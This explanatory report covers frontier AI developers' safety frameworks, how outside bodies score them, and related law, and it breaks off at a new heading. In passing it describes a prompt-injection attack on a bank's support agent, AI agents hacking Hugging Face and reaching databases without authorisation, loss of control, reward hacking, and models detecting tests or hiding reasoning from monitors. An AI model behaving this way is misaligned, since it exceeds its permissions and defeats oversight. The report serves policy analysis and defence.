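# Are frontier AI developers' safety practices adequate, and what can third-party safety tools add?

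## Who is responsible for making a frontier AI system safe?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as no more than a year behind the best systems. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the models inside these systems. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, each of which publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Many other organisations build products on the same models, resell access to them, or sell software meant to make them safer to use. The developers and these other organisations each control only part of the finished system.

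### How safety frameworks began

The template comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a research organisation, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR proposed that each developer specify the level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would have to stop deploying its models, or stop making them more capable, until those protections improved.

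Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt such a policy, on 19 September 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the UK government, Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

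In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, delivered in the UK that November, Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasoning behind the policy (Amodei, 2023). He argued that general progress in AI is predictable but the arrival of any specific skill, including a dangerous one, is not. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously developing a rocket boost. Under the policy, if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. One early threshold was the point at which a model becomes useful in practice for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Past that point, security had to be strong enough that no criminal or terrorist group could steal the model's weights (the numbers that encode what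 it has learned), and the released version had to withhold the dangerous information from everyone, even expert testers. Amodei conceded that this last condition would take research breakthroughs.

A month later, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and wrote in it that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be".

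Neither METR nor Amodei offered these policies as a replacement for law. Amodei called them a prototype for regulation. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, in a paragraph it revised after readers worried that it was presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation. METR also thought the policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones pressed ahead. It suggested that a developer could reserve the right to keep scaling in that situation, provided it openly told its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

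In May 2024 the practice spread well beyond its first adopters, when sixteen organisations, from Amazon and OpenAI to Mistral AI, Naver and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and has only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessment.

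Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also counted at least twelve in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, and noted that the number had more than doubled within the year. METR's index of published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no such framework; IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

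The law now places some safety duties on frontier developers, but they still write their own frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and a developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice that calls for a framework. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, the Californian law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

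### The severe risks

Most frameworks deal with a short list of dangers. A model could give people with only basic training the guidance they need to make a biological or chemical weapon. It could automate or strengthen cyberattacks, including those on power grids and other critical infrastructure. In a loss of control, an AI system would act against its developer's intentions and people could no longer correct it or shut it down, for instance because it had copied itself across many servers. Models could also automate the work of expert AI researchers, which could speed up AI development so much that protective measures fall behind.

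Companies differ in which risks they cover. In METR's comparison, they most often cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, while fewer address loss of control. Meta and G42 name only biological or chemical threats and cyberattacks. Cohere focuses on more everyday harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

Since 2023, evidence has emerged for some of these predicted dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. By November 2026, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to Ziosi and her co-authors.

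The threshold for catastrophic harm also varies. Anthropic originally set it at hundreds of billions of dollars. California's statute sets it at more than fifty deaths or more than one billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Both dollar amounts are far above the losses that an ordinary business worries about when it buys an AI product.

### Who controls what: a bank and its suppliers

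Suppose a bank wants a customer-service agent, a program that uses a commercial model to answer questions, look up transactions, freeze a lost card and refund small fees. The bank is the deployer because it builds a service on a model, in this case one made by another company.

The developer has the most control. It chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse some requests, tests it, and decides whether to release it. After release, it runs the service that receives the bank's requests, so it can filter and monitor them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this work into three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model in sealed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A customer such as the bank enters only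 at the third stage and has no say over the earlier ones, even though a model can do damage, or thieves can copy it, before any customer has used it.

A cloud provider may sit between the developer and the bank. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models both directly and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to the website that carries Amodei's speech. In the bank's case, the cloud provider runs the computers, manages the accounts that have access, and may add its own filters. Platform-level controls are the safeguards that the developer or the cloud provider builds into the service. The bank can adjust some of these controls but cannot rebuild them.

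The bank decides which customer records the agent can read, which actions it can take alone and which need an employee's approval. No developer could make these choices for the bank, because no developer knows which refunds are legitimate there. In *United States*, a post for the law firm Baker McKenzie, Tam advises companies that use frontier models to consider restricting the systems' permissions, to keep a way to suspend or disable anything the systems do autonomously, and to review their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

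Lastly, a vendor may sell the bank a third-party safety tool. A common type is the runtime guardrail, which sits outside the model and checks inputs, outputs or actions while the agent runs.

Suppose a fraudster uploads a "proof of payment" containing hidden text that instructs the agent to reveal another customer's balance, a trick called prompt injection. The developer may have trained the model to ignore such text, a platform filter may catch it, and the vendor's guardrail may catch it if the filter does not, but none of these is certain to work. Using developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of such attacks was falling, but that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The bank has a simpler remedy, which is to let the agent open only the records of the customer who has logged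 in. The agent then cannot reveal another customer's balance, whatever the hidden text says. Because any one safeguard can fail, developers and deployers combine several, which is known as defence in depth.

The division of responsibility changes if the bank picks an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The bank can then run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. The bank gains privacy and control, but takes on the filtering and monitoring that the developer would otherwise have done.

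Whichever model the bank picks, it depends on work by the developer that it cannot inspect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that deployers may inherit operational or liability risks from the developer, and suggest that deployers use outside assessments of frameworks to identify those risks.

### Evaluators, auditors and tool vendors

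"Third party" is a loose term in this field, and it covers organisations that do quite different jobs.

An external evaluator tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, then reports what it finds. METR does this, and the Seoul signatories agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and governments. An evaluator might discover that the model behind the bank's agent can plan a cyberattack. The developer might respond by delaying a release or adding a safeguard, but the evaluator does not block anything itself.

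An auditor checks a company against a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to have secure access to confidential information, so that they can verify the companies' claims and judge their systems and practices against outside standards. They write that most outside assessments today rest on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A company can pass an audit against a weak policy, so a clean result is only as informative as the standard used.

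A tool vendor's guardrail can block a fraudster's document when no evaluator or auditor is present, which is protection a bank doesn't get from reading a favourable evaluation. But the vendor works for the bank and sees the bank's traffic, which doesn't show how the developer trained the model, how well the developer guards the weights, or what the developer's staff do with unreleased models. A bank that has bought a guardrail therefore still hasn't had the developer checked.

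### Two meanings of "adequate"

One test of a developer's safety practices is whether the company does what its own policy promises. This is easier to check than whether the policy is adequate. California can now fine a large developer up to one million dollars for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. But the company can rewrite its policy. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* included nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 to 3.4. A policy can also be easy to meet because it requires little. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute judged that the leading developers' frameworks had become fuller but had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

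"Adequate" can also mean that the developer keeps risk at a level acceptable to the people who bear it. They include the bank and its customers, and also people who have never used an AI product but would be exposed to an engineered epidemic or a failed power grid. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside the companies bear the risks of frontier AI but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them. Compliance with a policy can settle whether practices are adequate in this sense only if the policy states how much risk the company accepts and someone outside the company has reason to think that amount tolerable. Stelling and colleagues conclude that, without more specific and binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have only a limited basis for making this judgement.

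A developer can satisfy either meaning without the other. It might miss a deadline in its own policy without endangering anyone. It might also keep every promise in a framework that covers only catastrophes while the bank's agent leaks ten thousand customers' records, a serious harm but one far below any catastrophic threshold. The bank can prevent much of that leak with its own permissions and a good guardrail, but it can't stop thieves from copying the model from the developer's servers.

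## What should a safety framework contain?

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have spent decades working out how much risk to accept, how to estimate the risk of a design, and how to show that their safeguards keep the risk low enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, adapts those methods to frontier AI. It divides risk management into four parts. In risk identification, the developer looks for what could go wrong. In risk analysis and evaluation, the developer decides how much risk to accept and measures the model against that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original paper, later turned the four parts into 65 criteria for scoring published safety frameworks.

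Campos and colleagues found that the companies' early policies made little use of this older literature. The policies generally lacked a clear limit on risk, any numerical estimate of it, and a systematic search for new dangers. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes twelve policies at length, so readers can compare their wording with the SaferAI standard. Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR quoted, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

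### Finding out what could go wrong

Under a complete commitment, the developer first considers the dangers that researchers have already described. It leaves one out only if scientists agree that the danger is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it records the reason. It then looks for dangers that nobody has described through open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed list of things to find. Campos and colleagues want outsiders to take part, with enough time and access, and the developer to promise not to suppress the results.

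A developer might have assessed a model's risk on the assumption that it could help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training. A model that can read very long documents can pick up the missing knowledge while someone is using it, so the developer has to redo the assessment.

For each serious danger, the developer then writes a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial mishap, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. Breaking the harm into steps helps because experts can estimate the likelihood of a single step, such as a criminal group finding a software flaw with a model's help, more easily than the likelihood of the whole catastrophe.

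Companies vary widely in how specifically they describe the harms they fear. G42, a technology company that signed the Seoul commitments, planned to monitor for the point at which a model "could facilitate biological security threats". Elsewhere it narrowed this to helping someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a weapon. That still describes the outcome more than the steps leading to it. Meta's framework included a scenario in which small groups of low or moderate skill "can consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". A tester could turn this scenario into an experiment with volunteers, a laboratory and a pass mark.

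### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

The paper's central mechanism begins with a risk tolerance, the greatest risk the developer will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm over some period. In aviation, the regulator sets this limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit for AI too, through a democratically legitimate process. Until they do, the paper wants each developer to publish its own risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

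Companies have usually stated how severe a harm they want to prevent, but not what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to bring risk down "to acceptable levels". Depending on how a company reads them, these phrases could allow a one per cent chance of catastrophe each year or a one-in-a-million chance.

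With a tolerance in place, the developer uses its risk models to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how much risk a model poses. Most will be scores on tests of dangerous skills. A score means little until someone links it to real-world events, so Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts can revise their estimates after discussing them. For example, the experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points, and the developer would then use that task as the test.

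The developer sets a threshold for each risk indicator and a matching one for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must meet the second. In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect the model's weights to level 3 on a published security scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

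The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on one another, so a developer that sets any two has also set the third. In principle, a developer could respond to a more dangerous model by building better safeguards. But Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist for the worst risks, so in practice a developer can mainly vary the model's capabilities. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the developer must pause development until they can.

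Some companies made firmer promises than others. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI's document outlined thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so it did not commit to using them. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, which cannot prevent harm that occurs before release.

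Most of this work can happen before the final training run. Developers can predict roughly how capable a model will be, and which thresholds it is likely to cross, from the computing power they plan to use. Campos and colleagues also prefer this timing because a team that designs its safeguards months before launch is under less commercial pressure.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to build and release a certain biological weapon. Without AI, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success. Tests suggest that help from a new model would raise this to 1 in 10,000. If every attacker had that help, the expected number of successful attacks would be 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. The developer's tolerance is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

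Let *d* be the share of attempts in which safeguards deny the attacker the model's help. Those attempts go back to the lower chance of success, so:

expected attacks a year = 100 × [(1 − *d*) × 1/10,000 + *d* × 1/1,000,000] = 0.01 − 0.0099*d*

This equals 0.001 when *d* = 0.009 ÷ 0.0099, or about 0.91, so the safeguards have to deny help in about 91% of attempts. The test result that revealed the hundredfold increase is the risk indicator, and 91% is the corresponding control threshold. If the best available safeguards denied help in only 80% of attempts, the expected rate would be about 0.002 a year, twice the tolerance, and the developer would have to hold the model back.

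Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the invented case | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Share of attempts in which safeguards must deny help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 91% |
| 200 attempts a year | 0.02 | 96% |
| 1,000 attempts a year | 0.1 | 100% |
| Model raises success to 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Model raises success to 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0% |
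| Success without the model is 1 in 200,000 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Tolerance is 0.005 a year | 0.01 | 51% |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the model's help, in one direction or the other, changes the answer from no safeguards to nearly perfect ones. In the row with 1,000 attempts, attackers without the model would already cause 0.001 attacks a year, which is the entire tolerance. The developer might reasonably reply that it should answer only for the risk it adds. On that basis, its safeguards would have to deny help in about 99% of the 1,000 attempts.

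A tolerance for added risk needs a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can make the tolerance ineffective. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors. This could let standards slip across the industry, because each new release would make the next one look less harmful by comparison.

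The unit of measurement needs the same care. The 91% refers to whole attempts, which can include several requests, since an attacker who is refused can ask again. If a filter stops 91% of harmful requests and each attacker makes ten independent requests, about 61% of attackers will get at least one answer. To stop 91% of these attackers, the filter would have to block about 99% of requests. A developer that reports its filter's success rate per request can therefore make the protection sound much better than it is.

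### False precision

The obvious objection to such a calculation is that its inputs are guesses. No developer has a record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate a rate. Campos and colleagues concede that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how harms would occur, and that current methods can't rigorously show that meeting a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework on similar grounds, saying they allow "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risk is still "nascent and evolving". A company that announced a required block rate of 91% would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have, and its staff could adjust the guesses until the model passed.

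Experience may not correct the guesses either. Older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but an engineered epidemic could be irreversible. A decade without an attack would also be weak evidence that a developer had kept to its tolerance. In the invented case, a developer that kept to its tolerance of 0.001 attacks a year would have a 99% chance of seeing no attack in ten years, and one that exceeded it tenfold would still have about a 90% chance.

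Campos and colleagues reply that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, because when it releases a model with a given set of safeguards, it accepts whatever risk remains. Outsiders cannot tell how much risk that is. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes any later weakening visible. If the developer in the example raised its tolerance from 0.001 to 0.005, anyone could see that it had agreed to five times the risk, but outsiders would not know if it relaxed its idea of what "sufficiently minimize" means.

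The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of the number. The complaint is a strong argument against treating 91% as a measurement, but a much weaker one against publishing the assumptions behind it. A company that hides its guesses still relies on them, and a biologist who could correct one never sees it. A developer could publish a range for each input and design its safeguards for the bad end of each range, which is roughly what Stelling and colleagues mean by safety margins.

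As a short-term compromise, Campos and colleagues also suggest that a developer could describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. For example, it could set a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then doesn't have to put a price on deaths, but it still has to estimate the probability, which was always the less certain of the two quantities. A threshold can also be testable without being a number, as Meta's laboratory scenario is. But a framework does need some condition that an outsider could find the company to have breached.

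### The safeguards

Campos and colleagues sort safeguards into three kinds and want a control indicator for each. Containment measures prevent people from stealing the model and prevent a model that acts on its own from escaping. The indicator for these measures is a security level, which outsiders should audit before anyone relies on it. Deployment measures, such as filters and customer identity checks, limit what people can do with a released model. A developer can measure them by how often users jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safety training), either in a standard test or in a month of real traffic.

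Assurance processes, the remaining kind, apply when a model is clearly capable of causing catastrophe and the developer needs positive evidence that it won't. One candidate is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and a possible indicator is the share of the network's components that researchers can explain faithfully. In early 2025 no assurance process could give strong guarantees for a large language model, so Campos and colleagues ask developers for a credible plan to develop one and a clear statement of the plan's assumptions.

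A vague commitment doesn't specify the level of protection. Amazon wrote that its development team would apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crossed a critical threshold, and G42 wrote that such a model would require "strict, proactive measures". Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. Outsiders can't judge whether an unnamed safeguard will be good enough, and the company doesn't find out until it already has a dangerous model.

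Developers also have to keep testing their models, because after release users find new ways to get more out of them, such as connecting them to other software or giving them more time to work, and attackers find new ways past the filters. Campos and colleagues want repeated tests during training and after release, in which testers try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. In METR's comparison, only seven of the twelve policies had a commitment of this kind. If testers don't try hard enough, a dangerous model will look safe and the if-then rule will never take effect.

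### Safety cases

Makers of other dangerous systems often have to combine all this evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Besides adding the safeguards its if-then rules require, a developer making a safety case has to persuade a sceptical reader that the result is safe enough.

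For frontier AI, the argument usually takes one of three forms. An inability argument holds that the model isn't capable of the harm, a control argument that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it, and an alignment argument that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that developers could base early cases on the inability argument already implicit in their frameworks, which test models for dangerous skills. That argument fails as soon as a model shows those skills in testing. The developer must then show that its safeguards work or that the model can be trusted, and both are much harder to prove than that a model failed a test.

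*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they control, specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider harm from intended use but not sabotage. A bank could do this for its customer-service agent. The boundary would contain the model, the agent's permissions and any guardrail, and the operating conditions would be logged-in customers asking about their own accounts. A general-purpose model has no such natural limits, because people use it for purposes its developer never listed. Its safety framework also has to cover deliberate misuse, which is one of the main things such a framework exists to prevent. Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI soon raises unsolved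 scientific questions about how such systems work.

OpenAI has nevertheless begun to move in this direction. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It does not demand full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

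The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for completing a task through an unintended and often risky shortcut, known as reward hacking. They should track whether models can recognise a test, and block further progress if this ability crosses a set threshold. The automated graders that score a model's work shouldn't see its written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it from the monitors. For containment, developers should let partly trained versions of the model attack the sealed environment that holds it, to find the gaps. They should keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and use a live monitor to alert staff and automatically pause the run before a misbehaving agent does harm.

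Some of this resembles the paired indicators of Campos and colleagues. A model's ability to recognise tests is a risk indicator with a threshold, and the share of bad actions that the monitor catches would be a natural control indicator. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. On 18 November OpenAI announced that it had introduced several new processes, including safety cases, and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

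Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making safety cases the main brake on AI development. Under the scheme he criticises, a company must convince third-party auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it fails. He thinks this might stop a company only when danger is already close, which could be too late. It would also miss dangers that don't come from deployment, such as the theft of a company's research methods. More fundamentally, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

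OpenAI's guidelines partly address the point about timing, because they apply during training. The UK government's AI Security Institute also sees a need for earlier controls, warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Neither document overcomes the deeper objection that a safety case for a dangerous model is only as good as the science behind it, which Campos and colleagues had already found lacking. Until that science improves, the more useful part of a safety case may be the list of things its authors could not show.

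### Who decides and who checks

Risk governance is the least technical of the four parts, and companies can copy most of it from other industries. A senior manager owns each risk and uses rules written beforehand to decide whether to go ahead. A chief risk officer advises and challenges that manager but doesn't make the decision, so the person warning about a risk isn't also responsible for meeting the deadline. A board committee oversees both. Internal auditors report to the board rather than to the managers they inspect, and outside auditors supply expertise the company lacks. Staff need a safe way to raise concerns, because employees at every level have reasons to withhold bad news from their superiors.

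Campos and colleagues suggest that the company also keep a risk register, an up-to-date list of each risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the indicators that apply to it. The register would let the company tell an outsider who is responsible for a particular risk, such as the theft of a model.

OpenAI's documents contain both firm and loose wording on governance. Its Preparedness Framework states that an internal Safety Advisory Group "reviews and approves" OpenAI's accounts of how harm might occur. OpenAI's November 2026 description of how it moves models from training to release states that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the same group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers can't tell from that wording which decisions must go to the group, or whether it can block one. Stelling and colleagues found the same uncertainty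 across the industry about who has the final word or a veto.

### Other yardsticks

The Campos standard has two well-known alternatives. METR's is a list of nine elements that it found in existing policies:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that bring out a model's full abilities
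- a timetable for testing
- accountability
- a process for updating the policy

All twelve companies had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates. The list of common practices doesn't include a stated risk tolerance.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes seven criteria, which graders mark from A to F using 21 indicators. The criteria fall into three groups: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can verify both. The first group includes credibility and robustness. Credibility depends on a clear causal account of how the framework reduces risk, supported by evidence and expert opinion. Robustness depends on safety margins, backup measures, stress tests and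 regular revision.

Suppose a company promises to filter out dangerous questions about biology. METR's table would list the filter as a deployment safeguard. Campos and colleagues would ask what share of harmful requests the filter must stop and why the company chose that share. A grader using the rubric would look for evidence that the filter works and ask what happens if it doesn't.

The rubric is the most demanding of the three in one respect, because it doesn't treat current best practice as the ceiling. Alaga and colleagues accept that an ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify their safety. The rubric is also the most subjective. They admit that many criteria are hard to measure, that graders may disagree, and that all seven criteria get equal weight although they are unlikely to matter equally. It also contains no sample commitments,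 so a company with a poor grade may not know what to write instead. A company drafting a policy would find the Campos standard more useful, while the rubric is better for someone who suspects that a well-drafted policy wouldn't work.

### What the law requires

The law requires less than any of these standards. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be defined in terms of the model's capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory may add estimates of risk to its tiers but doesn't have to, so it can satisfy this part of the Code without saying what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

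California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The company decides where to set its thresholds and whether to divide them into tiers. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

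Partly in response to these laws, OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal use, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. The older *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest threshold. OpenAI (2026) said that this document is still the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that exceed current legal requirements. Because California can fine a company for breaching its own framework, any developer has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't cover.

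## How do published frameworks score?

Developers write their own frameworks, so outsiders need to judge how good they are, and two non-profit organisations have tried. SaferAI, which developed the four-part standard, scored twelve frameworks against it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades developers twice a year on a wider range of safety practices, including their frameworks.

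Stelling and colleagues published the SaferAI study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best provision from the twelve companies' frameworks for each criterion would score 51%.

### How SaferAI marked them

The study scores each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in all. Stelling and colleagues published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four parts and another did it for the fourth, risk governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers read only the frameworks, not research papers or the reports that accompany new models, partly because such documents may record something a company did once and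 then dropped, and partly because the largest companies publish the most.

Each score takes one of seven values. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The higher marks are 75%, 90% and 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may" do so.

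Meta's mark for setting a risk tolerance shows how the scores are calculated. Meta earned 75% for describing a tolerance in words, because it listed catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. It earned 10% on attaching probabilities to those outcomes, because it had only expressed a hope of quantifying risks, and zero on giving a fully numerical tolerance. The average of these three marks, 28%, counts for four-fifths of the mark for setting a tolerance. The other fifth depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for instance whether it consulted the public, and Meta scored zero on that. Its mark for setting a tolerance is therefore 22%, the highest of the twelve.

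The four parts of the standard each contribute a quarter of the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
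| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Anthropic and OpenAI are one percentage point apart, and the study's own figures are inconsistent by at least that much. An appendix still lists Anthropic at 35%, and the discussion gives G42's governance score as 42%, while the main results give 38%. The gap between the top two companies and the rest is much larger than these discrepancies.

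The smaller companies lower the median only slightly. Among the five companies the study treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), the median is 21%.

Some of the lowest-scoring companies also wrote a different kind of document. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular uses of AI, not just catastrophes. Cohere said it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because research into the likelihood of such harms lacked mature methods and clear accounts of the threat. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere only 10% for justifying its exclusions. Someone who shares Cohere's view of the research would find that score harsh.

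### What almost every framework lacks

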